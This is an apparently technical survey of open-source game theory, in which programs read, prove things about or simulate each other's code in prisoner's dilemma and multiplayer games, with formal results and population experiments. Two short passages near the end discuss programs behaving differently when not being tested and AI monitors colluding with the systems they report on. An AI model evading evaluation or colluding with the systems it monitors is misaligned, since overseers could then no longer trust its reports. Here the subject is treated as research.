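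DupocBots can also cooperate with each other when their choices are partly random. In one variant, the program looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. If q = 0.9, two copies playing each other both cooperate at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random choices are independent.

### Swapping C and D

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when the two play each other, but could not prove it. The programs are mirror images, which suggests that they make opposite moves. But a proof system may not treat C and D alike, so a proof about cooperation could be longer than the matching proof about defection.

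Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in November 2026 by specifying a proof system, S, that is symmetrical between the two moves. It consists of PA with two extra symbols, one for C and one for D, and an axiom that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Swapping the symbols for C and D throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Duclaux and colleagues also had to write the programs' names in a way that changes with the swap, since an ordinary code number would stay the same.

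The rest of the argument is short.

1. Swapping C and D in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot's code.
2. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. After the swap, this becomes a proof that DupocBot defects against CupodBot, which is what CupodBot is looking for.
3. Matching proofs have the same length, so if the programs have the same limit, both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. This is impossible, because DupocBot never cooperates with a defector.
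5. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets -1.

This holds however high the limit is set for both programs. Each searches for a proof of a true statement, but neither finds one within the limit. CupodBot therefore loses to an opponent that is certain to defect, even though it can read all of the opponent's code.

### A corrected example

Critch and colleagues also designed programs that look for proofs of "if" statements. One of them, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". It cooperates with copies of itself and with DupocBot. No opponent can exploit it, because when it cooperates, the statement it proved implies that its opponent cooperates too.

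A related program, DIMCID, defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and cooperates otherwise. It is meant to avoid exploitation, and Critch and colleagues gave the example of it cooperating with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that this example is wrong and that, with a high enough limit, DIMCID defects against every program.

The error arises because, in logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. Suppose there is a proof that DIMCID defects. Then DIMCID finds a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", whatever the opponent does, and so it defects. A proof that it defects would therefore make it defect, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The same kind of reasoning led the agent in *Embedded Agency* to take 5 dollars instead of 10. In a match with DupocBot, DIMCID's mistake leaves both programs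 with 0, which answers another question that Critch and colleagues had left open.

### Checking the proofs by computer

Such arguments are easy to get wrong by hand, as the gap in Critch's proof and the DIMCID example show. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems. The researchers designed the definitions and main statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code in about two months. A reader who trusts Lean and the logic library the project uses needs to check only ten definitions.

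About 96,000 of the lines support a single fact about S. If a statement has a proof, then S can also prove that this proof exists, and the second proof is not too much longer than the first. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the second proof's length grows in proportion to the first's. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker limit, a polynomial of degree 16. The weaker limit is enough because the argument for the bounded theorem applies this fact only to proofs that are very short compared with k.

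### Outcomes that depend on an open question

Some matches remain undecided because one program would have to prove that another program's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with CupodTrollBot, which defects only if it can prove that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's. Against DupocBot, it finds no such proof and cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate in return if it can prove, in at most k symbols, that CupodTrollBot cooperates. To do so, it must prove that CupodTrollBot's search, which also covers proofs of up to k symbols, finds nothing.

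Proofs of this kind are not always available. Suppose a program searches for a proof that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the proved statement would be false. So it defects, which makes the statement true, but no proof of it fits within the limit.

In the match with CupodTrollBot, the missing fact is a limited form of consistency. A system with a contradiction could prove anything, so a proof that a search fails also shows that the system has no short contradictions. For any number n, S can prove that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction, because there are only finitely many proofs to check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that this consistency proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε greater than 0, but nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough.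 Duclaux and colleagues call this question the bounded consistency problem.

If DupocBot can find its proof about CupodTrollBot, about n symbols are enough for it, and both programs cooperate and get 2. If it cannot, DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets -1. Duclaux and colleagues study 12 programs, which form 78 pairings, counting matches between copies. The outcome is proven for 69 of these, and the other nine depend on questions of this kind. In their experiments on how cooperation spreads, they try both possible answers.

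PrudentBot also has a version with a limited search. It still defects against CooperateBot, but whether it cooperates with DupocBot or with its own copies depends on the open question. To cooperate, it has to prove that these programs defect against DefectBot, which they do only after a search fails. The unlimited PrudentBot could use the extra axiom in PA+1 for this proof. A program with a limited search can only raise its limit, and nobody has shown that this is enough.

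### The cost of searching

The search is the main practical obstacle. The sample code by Critch and colleagues goes through every string of characters in alphabetical order and checks whether each one is a valid proof. With 100 possible characters, there are 10²⁰ strings of ten characters, and each further character multiplies the number by 100. A useful proof is far longer than ten characters. Duclaux and colleagues call the search computationally impractical and establish the outcomes by proving theorems about the programs instead of running them.

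However, the order of the search does not affect the theorems. Critch and colleagues point out that if the programmers put the right proof first in the list, two DupocBots finish in a fraction of a second. This helps only against opponents the programmers expected. For others, the program would need a search that concentrates on promising proofs, as existing proof software does. Critch and colleagues conjecture that such a DupocBot could run on an ordinary computer.

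The program's author also has to choose the limit, and Levine's open problems include finding the smallest value at which two copies cooperate. If the limit is too low, two DupocBots defect and get 0 each. A limit that is too low is worse for CupodBot, which gets -1 whenever it fails to recognise a defector.

A program that always cooperates gets 2 against DupocBot if its code is simple enough for DupocBot to verify, but -1 if the code is so tangled that the proof exceeds DupocBot's limit. Authors who expect to meet DupocBot therefore have a reason to write programs that are easy to analyse.

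The choice of proof system can also matter. Two FairBots cooperate under a wide range of systems, but the proof that DupocBot beats CupodBot relies on the symmetry between C and D in S. In a system where proofs about one move are shorter, the two searches need not succeed or fail together, so the proof no longer applies. A program can avoid proof systems by running its opponent's code instead, if it has some way to stop the endless regress. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) considers how different kinds of programs fare against each other.

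## Writing a program that runs its opponent's code

Running an opponent's code is simpler than searching for proofs about it, and it works even when the code is too complicated to reason about. But if two programs each start by running the other, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by giving the program a small chance of cooperating without running anything.

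### A small chance of stopping

The program's full name is εGroundedFairBot, or grounded FairBot for short. For the prisoner's dilemma, it needs only a few lines:

```
grounded_fairbot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return Cooperate
    return opponent(grounded_fairbot)
```

Here ε (epsilon) is a small probability. If ε is 0.1 and two grounded FairBots meet, the first has a 10% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it runs the second, which also has a 10% chance of cooperating at once and otherwise runs the first, and so on.

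The chain goes beyond n levels with probability (1 - ε)ⁿ. This shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the programs stop with probability 1. The average number of levels is 1/ε, which is 10 here, and the chain goes beyond 50 levels only about 0.5% of the time. The programs still stop with probability 1 if only one of them has an ε above 0, because the chain keeps returning to that program.

The innermost run always cooperates, because the chain can end only when a run cooperates. Each run around it copies the move of the run directly inside it, up to the real match. Both programs therefore cooperate, whatever their coins show.

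### How large ε can be

Suppose one author instead submits a program that defects against grounded FairBot with probability p. Grounded FairBot simulates this program with probability 1 - ε, so it defects with probability (1 - ε)p. With the standard payoffs, a player's own defection always adds 1 to its payoff, and the other player's defection always subtracts 3. The author who switched therefore gets, on average,

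2 + p - 3(1 - ε)p = 2 + p(1 - 3(1 - ε)).

This is no more than 2 if 3(1 - ε) is at least 1, so two grounded FairBots are a program equilibrium when ε is at most 2/3.

Unlike FairBot, grounded FairBot can lose to a defector. With ε = 0.1, it cooperates with DefectBot 10% of the time, so it averages -0.1 and DefectBot averages 0.3. With ε = 0.01, it loses only 0.01 on average, but two copies, which always cooperate with each other, then need 100 levels on average to do so. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a clever compiler could save most of this work by recognising both programs, drawing the number of levels at random and skipping the nested runs.

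The opponent must also be unable to predict grounded FairBot's coin. In a strictly closed game, an opponent can use the seed to work out whether grounded FairBot will cooperate outright. It can then defect in those matches, scoring 3, and cooperate in the others, scoring 2.

### The link to repeated games

The nested runs resemble the rounds of a repeated game. The innermost run is like the first round, when there is no earlier move to react to, and the real match is like the last round. Grounded FairBot plays tit-for-tat in this imaginary game.

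The payoffs match as well. Suppose a repeated prisoner's dilemma ends with probability ε after each round. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat gets -1 in the first round and 0 in every later round. For ε = 0.1, multiplying this total by ε gives -0.1, which is what grounded FairBot gets against DefectBot.

Oesterheld's construction works for any two-player game. The program's author chooses an opening move and a response to each move that the opponent might make in the simulation. For example, a forgiving version of grounded FairBot might respond to a simulated defection by defecting only with probability f. A defector gains 1 and loses 3(1 - ε)f on average, so with ε = 0.1 the program has to punish at least 37% of simulated defections to make defection unprofitable.

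The program can't play some well-known strategies, because it runs only one simulation and learns only the opponent's last move. Grim trigger needs the whole history. Win-stay, lose-switch needs the program's own last move as well as the opponent's, because it repeats its own move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected.

### Opponents that always cooperate

Like FairBot, grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Oesterheld told Filan that this may not be a mistake, because an author can use CooperateBot as part of a trap.

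The author chooses at random from a series of programs. Level 0 is CooperateBot, and each higher level runs its opponent against the program one level below and copies the opponent's move. Suppose the author submits level 0 half the time, level 1 a quarter of the time, and so on. An opponent that defects only against CooperateBot gains 1 in half of its matches but loses 3 in the quarter where it meets level 1, so it is 0.25 worse off on average.

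Such traps are plausible if the opponent's author knows the literature. If the author may just have written a bad program, exploiting CooperateBot makes more sense. Grounded FairBot could first check whether its opponent ever uses the code it receives, and defect if not, but Oesterheld considers such checks a trick rather than a solution. Ideally, grounded FairBot would find out whether its opponent would still cooperate if grounded FairBot defected. Running the opponent against grounded FairBot doesn't show this, and running it against a program that defects only shows how it responds to different code.

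### Three or more players

The obvious extension to two opponents is to run both of their programs. Each run then starts 2(1 - ε) further runs on average. With ε = 0.1 this is 1.8, so the tenth level alone averages about 357 runs.

Worse, the programs usually never finish. Let h be the probability that a run finishes. It finishes if it stops at once, or if it starts two simulations and both finish, so

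h = ε + (1 - ε)h².

The solutions for the probability that a run finishes are 1 and ε/(1 - ε), and Cooper and colleagues show that the smaller one is correct. With ε = 0.1, only one run in nine finishes. An ε above 1/2 would make a run finish with probability 1, but the programs would then ignore their opponents more than half the time.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions the workaround of running only one opponent, picked at random. Consider a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each cooperator gives 1 to every player, including itself, and each defector keeps 2. Each program cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise runs a random opponent and copies its move. If one player instead defects with probability q, the other two each defect with probability q(1 - ε)/(1 + ε), counting the defections they copy from each other. On average, the first player gains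 q from its own defections and loses twice the probability that each of the others defects, so it does not benefit from defecting if ε is at most 1/3.

This works because a defection punishes everyone, so nobody needs to know who defected first. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which the players do need to know. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 to everyone, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If player 1 runs only player 2's program and it defects, player 2 may have defected without provocation or may be punishing player 3. Player 1 therefore cannot tell whom to punish, and no choice of simulation probabilities makes cooperation stable.

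### Shared random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solve this by making all the simulations stop at the same point. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and each does the following.

1. Count the numbers before the first one that is below ε, and call this count T.
2. If T is 0, play the opening move.
3. Otherwise, run every player's program, including its own, on shortened lists with the first T numbers removed, then the first T - 1, and so on down to 1.
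4. Treat the results as the history of a repeated game, and choose the move for round T + 1.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so T is 3.

| Numbers removed | The list now begins | Round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.62 | 4 (the real match) |

Each simulation has a smaller count than the run that started it, so the nesting is at most T levels deep. A program cannot detect whether it is in a simulation, because a list that begins with 0.81 and 0.04 could equally belong to a real match. The program also has the full history, so it can play grim trigger or determine which player defected first.

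The number of runs still grows quickly. With three players and T = 9, its average value when ε = 0.1, each program triggers 262,143 runs, but only 27 of these are distinct. If the programs store and reuse results, the average running time grows only polynomially with 1/ε. Otherwise, it is infinite for small ε.

With shared random numbers, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players. An equilibrium of such programs can produce any average payoffs that the players could reach together, with a shared lottery if necessary, as long as every player gets more than their punishment payoff and ε is small enough. In the earlier game in which two players compete for a prize, the programs can use the shared numbers as a coin toss and get 5 each, which Tennenholtz's programs could not do.

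The main example has three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing, even if one of them has hired a lawyer. But if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. If the programs cooperate until someone defects and hire lawyers in every round after that, a defector gains 4 once and then loses 1 in each later round. There are (1 - ε)/ε later rounds on average, so cooperation is stable if ε is at most 1/5.

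Programs may also have private random numbers, and a simulation with different numbers could produce a different move. If a simulated program uses its private numbers, the others receive a marker in place of its move and can punish that player. The programmers have to agree on this rule, on the list and on ε. If they choose different values of ε, the programs still stop but no longer play an ordinary repeated game.

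*Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) had already used a shared source of randomness to make programs with several opponents halt. In that version, each program reveals the probabilities of its moves instead of a single move, so the others need to simulate it only once. The paper also covers players with private information.

### Separate random numbers

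If there is no shared list, each program has to use its own numbers in its simulations. It can still find out how the others behave on average, but its imaginary game is no longer the same as theirs, so one program may simulate a defection that another does not.

This matters to the pirates, because a single lawyer is useless. Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects 10% of the time, and lets the first number after the one below ε decide. Removing numbers from the front of the list never reaches this number, so in any one player's simulations pirate 1 either defects in every round or in none. Pirates 2 and 3 each detect a defection at most 10% of the time, independently of each other and of what pirate 1 does in the real match. Both hire lawyers at most 1% of the time, so pirate 1 averages at least

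0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × (0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 10) ≈ 10.39.

Pirates 2 and 3 could respond by defecting instead, which would reduce pirate 1's average to about 8.7 if ε is small. But if pirate 1 defected 75% of the time, it would average at least 10.66 against that response and at least 10.75 against the lawyers. Cooper and colleagues show that mixing the two responses does not help either, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of these programs.

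Other programs that only simulate cannot achieve it either. Each such program is effectively placed in a random round and can react only to what the others would do in earlier rounds. Let t be the latest round that pirate 1 reaches at least 75% of the time, and suppose pirate 1 defects from round t on. To deter this, pirate 2 has to reach round t + 1 at least 75% of the time. But pirate 2 could then defect from round t + 1 on, and to deter that, pirate 1 would have to reach round t + 2 at least 75% of the time, which contradicts t being the latest such round.

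The problem disappears if each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's move. Each punishment then lowers the payoff by the same amount whether or not another happens at the same time, and the folk theorem holds for independent strategies. Two examples are the prisoner's dilemma at the standard payoffs and the game in which player 1 can take 3 from player 2 or 3. In the second game, a defector gains 5 but loses 3 to player 1's punishment and 3 to the other player's defection, each with probability 1 - ε. Cooperation is stable if ε is at most 1/6.

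A program can sometimes do better by simulating an opponent more than once. In another of the paper's examples, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 then either keeps all $6 or returns $4. If player 2's program always returns the $4 without running any other program, player 1's program can run it any number of times without causing an infinite regress.

Player 1 needs to run player 2's program more than once. If player 1 sends the money whenever a single simulation returns it, player 2 can do better by keeping everything 25% of the time. This earns player 2 an average of 0.75 × (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6) = $2.25, compared with $2 from always returning the money. If player 1 runs the program twice and sends the money only when both simulations return it, the same plan earns player 2 only $1.69, and always returning the money is best.

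### Which programs cooperate with each other

Two people who both want their programs to cooperate may write them in different ways. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* proves that FairBot, CIMCIC, grounded FairBot and a modified PrudentBot all cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, and that every pair of them is a program equilibrium if ε is at most 2/3. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of them.

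FairBot and grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, grounded FairBot certainly does too, either because of its coin flip or by copying FairBot. A proof that grounded FairBot cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, which would make the proved statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The argument for CIMCIC is shorter, because CIMCIC needs to prove only that its own cooperation leads to its opponent's, and this follows directly from grounded FairBot's code.

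Grounded FairBot fails PrudentBot's original test because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. The modified PrudentBot therefore requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. With ε = 0.1, it cooperates with grounded FairBot if θ is at most 0.9. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and gets an average payoff of 0.3 instead of 2.

These proofs mostly ignore limits on proof length, so it is less certain that PrudentBot belongs in the group once its search has a limit. Grounded FairBot is also no longer fast against a program like DupocBot, because it has to run that opponent's whole proof search.

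### Text comparison, proof and simulation

The table compares the main programs of each kind. The last row goes beyond the prisoner's dilemma.

| | Text comparison | Proof | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Running cost** | One pass through the code | Usually an impractically long search | About 1/ε nested runs with two players |
| **Tolerance of rewording** | None | Good, if the reworded code is still easy to prove things about | Complete, if the code behaves the same way |
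| **Against a program that always cooperates** | CliqueBot defects and gets 3 | FairBot cooperates and gets 2; PrudentBot defects and gets 3 | Grounded FairBot cooperates and gets 2 |
| **Attainable outcomes** | Any that independent strategies can produce, if each player gets at least the punishment payoff | Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma; no general folk theorem yet | With shared random numbers, any in which each player gets more than the punishment payoff; fewer without them |

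For a two-player prisoner's dilemma with hidden coins, grounded FairBot is the most practical choice. It is short, runs on an ordinary computer, and can deal with a large neural network, even though it may be impossible to prove anything useful about one. Text comparison suits a game like the pirates' better if the authors can agree on one file but have no shared source of random numbers.

### Open questions

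Nobody knows exactly which outcomes simulation can support without shared random numbers. Cooper and colleagues leave open, even for two players, whether simulating programs can reach every outcome that passes their test for small deviations and gives both players more than their punishment payoffs. They sketch a program that samples each opponent's behaviour several times in early rounds, but do not prove how much it can achieve.

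It is also unclear how well the authors could create a shared list themselves. Each could put a random seed in their program, and the programs could combine the seeds to generate the list, as in the shared lottery of Kalai and colleagues. But a finite seed allows only finitely many lists, so there is a latest possible round. A program that recognised this round could rule out being in a simulation and defect safely. Cooper and colleagues hope that long seeds would make the round too hard to find and the gain from finding it very small.

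Oesterheld told Filan that he expects a full folk theorem to hold for programs that search for proofs and share random numbers, perhaps for ones that combine proof and simulation, but nobody has published a proof of this. Researchers also lack a formal definition of robustness. They agree that an extra space in a program's code should not destroy cooperation, but not on how a program should respond to an opponent that cooperates only 95% of the time.

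## When the code is only partly known or something outside interferes

The programs in the earlier sections mostly rely on a closed game, in which the code that runs is the code the reader received, nothing outside the game affects it, and players act only through legal moves. Each condition can fail, and each failure removes a different part of the reader's control.

### Interference from outside

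Suppose a program has found a forced win that takes 50 turns, but each turn carries a 1% chance that something outside the game, such as a power cut, ruins the plan. If the risks are independent, the plan works with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The program can no longer force a win, because no strategy guarantees one.

Short plans are affected much less. Suppose the win is worth 10, a ruined plan is worth 0, and the program could instead secure a payoff of 7 in five turns.

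| Plan | Payoff if it succeeds | Turns | Chance of survival | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced win | 10 | 50 | 60.5% | 6.05 |
| Less ambitious plan | 7 | 5 | 95.1% | 6.66 |

In a closed game the program should play for the win, but here it should choose the five-turn plan, which has a smaller reward. The five-turn plan is better whenever its reward is more than 0.99⁴⁵, or about 64%, of the reward for winning. If the plan remains available throughout the game, the program should switch to it when the win is 41 or more turns away and keep playing for the win when it is 40 or fewer turns away.

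Backward induction can handle this kind of risk the way it handles dice, by averaging over the possible outcomes, but only if the probability is known. At a risk of 0.1% per turn, the forced win averages 9.51 and is clearly the better plan again. If someone who wants the plan to fail can choose when to interfere, the program has to treat that person as another opponent.

### Core War: programs that overwrite each other

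In Core War, a programming game from 1984, the aim is to damage the opponent's code. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which programs share a circular memory of about 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction, and take turns executing one. The last program running wins. The memory does not separate code from data, so a program can write a DAT instruction, which stops whatever tries to execute it, into its opponent's path.

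A classic four-cell program called Dwarf does this blindly. It writes a DAT into every fifth cell, using three instructions per write, so it covers its 1,600 targets in 4,800 turns. It will eventually hit any program longer than four cells that stays in one place. Imp, also a classic, is a single instruction that copies itself into the next cell and then moves there. If Imp runs into Dwarf, it usually overwrites part of Dwarf's code. Dwarf then jumps back to a cell that now holds Imp's instruction and becomes a second Imp, and the battle ends in a draw.

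Core War undermines planning against known code, because such planning treats the opponent's program as a fixed rule. In Core War, that program is part of the state, and either side's moves can change it. Anyone who knew the whole memory could still work out the result by running the battle. But the programs start in random places and are not given their opponents' locations, so control depends on finding the other program and damaging it first.

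Kumar and colleagues tested how well a Core War program developed against one opponent does against others. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from 2025, to evolve a program against each of 294 human-written ones. They showed the model only the program it was revising, and used battles against the target to choose which revisions to keep. After 1,000 rounds of revision per target, the evolved programs together beat or tied with 96.3% of the human programs, but a single evolved program beat or tied with only 27.9% on average.

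The gap resembles the difference between having a reply to each opponent and having one strategy for all of them. The first figure is generous, because it counts a human-written program if any evolved program beat or tied with it, even one evolved against a different opponent. In a second experiment, each new program had to fight all its predecessors, and the programs became steadily better against human-written programs they had never met. One of the best beat about 80% of them. There were still cycles in which program A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, but 77% fewer than when each new program had to fight only its latest predecessor.

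Reading the code without running it gave a rough idea of a program's strength. A simple statistical model based on a numerical summary of the code's text explained 46% of the variation in how many human programs each evolved program could beat or tie with.

### Code that changes after the opponent reads it

A player might show one program and run another, in which case the opponent responds only to the program it was shown. Duclaux and colleagues prove how much is lost this way in a model where each program receives a signal about its opponent instead of the opponent's exact code.

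They say that a player has undetectable deviations if the following holds for every program π the player might submit, every signal that program might receive, and every move x. There is another program ρ that

1. looks the same as π to the opponent, and
2. plays x when it receives that signal.

If both players can deviate without being detected, the program equilibria without randomisation produce exactly the same set of outcomes as the base game's Nash equilibria without randomisation.

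To prove this, suppose the players' moves in a program equilibrium are a and b, and a is not a best response to b. The first player can switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but plays a best response to b. The opponent's program receives the same signal and still plays b, so the first player gains, which contradicts the equilibrium. Therefore a must be a best response to b, and by the same argument b must be a best response to a. Conversely, programs that always play the moves of a base-game equilibrium are an equilibrium whatever the signals are.

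In the prisoner's dilemma, two DupocBots, which cooperate only if they can prove that the opponent will, no longer form an equilibrium, because a player who secretly replaces one of them with a defector gets 3 instead of 2. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium left. In Chicken, both drivers swerving is no longer an equilibrium, but the outcomes in which only one swerves still are.

One untrustworthy player is enough to end cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. That player must play a best response, which is to defect, so the other player does better by defecting too.

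Testing a program deters cheating only if the program cannot tell a test from the real match. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a player can change its program's behaviour on any input outside the test set without the tester noticing. They connect this with the concern that AI systems may notice when someone is evaluating them.

The theorem's condition is strict, because every set of programs that look alike must contain at least one program for each move. With eight programs and two moves, an opponent can therefore receive at most four different signals. If it can receive five, the theorem no longer applies. Cooperation is still not guaranteed in that case, so Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments.

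### Eight programs that read each other fully

The experiments use the prisoner's dilemma at the standard payoffs and begin with exact code. The players choose from eight programs.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Runs the opponent against CooperateBot and copies its move |
| DBot | Runs the opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite |
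| OBot | Cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |
| DupocBot | Cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates |
| CupodBot | Defects only if it finds a proof that the opponent defects |

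Players may randomise over these programs, so there are infinitely many equilibria. A computer can still list the 21 extreme equilibria, which fall into three groups. All the other equilibria are mixtures of these.

| Group | Extreme equilibria | What each player submits | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | DupocBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 1 | 2 |
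| Partial cooperation | 1 | CooperateBot 1/2, OBot 1/3, EBot 1/6 | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | DefectBot, alone or with OBot 1/3 of the time | 0 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DupocBot at least 1/9 of the time, and no other program is essential. Suppose a player submits CooperateBot with probability c, TitForTatBot with probability t and DupocBot otherwise. DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from the others, so it averages 3c. OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot and 3 from TitForTatBot, which it exploits, so it averages 2c + 3t. If either average exceeded 2, the opponent would switch to that program. So c + t is at most 2/3 + 2/9 = 8/9, which leaves at least 1/9 for DupocBot.

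Duclaux and colleagues then asked which equilibrium a population would reach. In their model, programs meet at random, and each program's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average:

growth rate of a program's share = its average payoff - the population's average payoff.

All 1,000 populations that started with random shares of the eight programs reached full cooperation. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but DupocBot can spread among defectors. DupocBot gets 0 against DefectBot, the same as DefectBot gets against itself, and 2 against its own copies. In a population of these two programs where DupocBot has a share d, it averages 2d and DefectBot averages 0.

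DupocBot survived in every run, with a final share of at least 15%. It coexisted with both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot in 955 runs, with only TitForTatBot in 30, and with only CooperateBot in 7, and it was alone in 8. The three programs all cooperate with each other, so none has an advantage over the others once the exploiters are gone.

### How far the results depend on the choice of programs

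The result might depend on the selection of programs, since there were only eight and they were hand-picked, so Duclaux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other sets. They also checked the two matches in the original set whose outcomes nobody has proved, DupocBot against DBot and against EBot. The main results assume that DupocBot cannot find a short enough proof in these matches and so defects. In the last row of the table, DupocBot can find one, and both programs cooperate.

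| Programs | Groups of equilibria | Populations that reach full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| The eight without CupodBot | 3 | 100% |
| The original eight | 3 | 100% |
| The eight and two "trolls" | 3 | 97.5% |
| The eight, the trolls, CIMCIC and DIMDID | 3 | 100% |
| The original eight, with the other answer to the unproved matches | 5 | 95.9% |

Each troll cooperates with every program except the one it targets. DupocTrollBot defects against DupocBot but cooperates even with DefectBot, so DefectBot gets 3 from it and DupocBot gets 0. This can make DupocBot so rare that it hardly ever meets a copy of itself, and it then recovers extremely slowly. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. It restores full cooperation because it acts much like DupocBot but is not the troll's target. DIMDID applies the same rule to defection, defecting if it can prove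 that its own defection implies its opponent's.

If the unproved matches are resolved the other way, there are two more partly cooperative equilibria, but no population settled at either. The 4.1% of populations that did not reach full cooperation were still defecting when the simulation ended.

The finding that cooperation usually wins therefore holds up well for these sets of programs. But the random starting shares make that outcome more likely, because they almost always include a fair number of DupocBots. A harder test would be a population to which authors keep adding new programs aimed at DupocBot.

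### Lowering the transparency

In the next experiment, each program receives a belief, which is a list of how likely it is to be facing each of the eight programs. In the robot example, Alice knew the other program but not its random choice, whereas here the identity of the other program is uncertain.

The belief gives more weight to programs that resemble the real opponent. Duclaux and colleagues measure the distance between two programs in two ways. The behavioural distance is the number of opponents against which the programs make different moves. The syntactic distance is the number of edits needed to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program. If d is the distance between the real opponent and a candidate, the candidate's probability is proportional to e^(-d/T), so a higher T spreads the belief more widely.

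Each program then cooperates if the candidates it would normally cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, its level of caution, and otherwise defects. Suppose DupocBot faces a copy of itself under the behavioural measure with T = 1. It assigns 67% probability to DupocBot, 9% each to OBot, TitForTatBot and CupodBot, and about 5% to the other four together. It normally cooperates with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot, which total 77%, so it cooperates if its caution is 0.7 but defects if it is 0.8. DupocBot can also now be exploited, because the real opponent may be one of the unlikely candidates.

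To compare the two measures, Duclaux and colleagues define the transparency level t as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent that a random draw from the belief removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so t = 0.48 means the draw removes an average of 1.44 bits. They tested values of t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The table gives the lowest tested value at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

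| Caution | Behavioural measure | Syntactic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency increases. With a caution of 0.8 and the behavioural measure, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection. At t = 0.48, full cooperation is an equilibrium and every simulated population reaches it. More cautious programs need more transparency to cooperate, and programs that require certainty need full transparency. The kind of information also matters. Compared with the behavioural measure, the syntactic measure supports cooperation at lower transparency when caution is low and at higher transparency when caution is high.

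Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges under the behavioural measure: t = 0.03 at caution 0.7, 0.13 to 0.15 at caution 0.8, and 0.34 to 0.37 at caution 0.9. In these ranges, CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot keep displacing one another, and about 20% of matches end in mutual cooperation.

The single threshold also depends on the answer assumed for the unproved matches. With the other answer, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but at the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency.

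The results also depend on the threshold rule. Under both measures, the real opponent has the highest probability in the belief whenever t is above 0, so a program that assumed its opponent was the most likely candidate would be right even at t = 0.01. The thresholds therefore show how much certainty these cautious programs need, and cleverer programs might cooperate with much less.

Duclaux and colleagues have a practical reason to look for such thresholds. Some proposals for supervising AI systems rely on one system to report on another. Cooperation between the two would be collusion, so the designer would want to keep transparency below the threshold.

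### Seeing only how similar the opponent is

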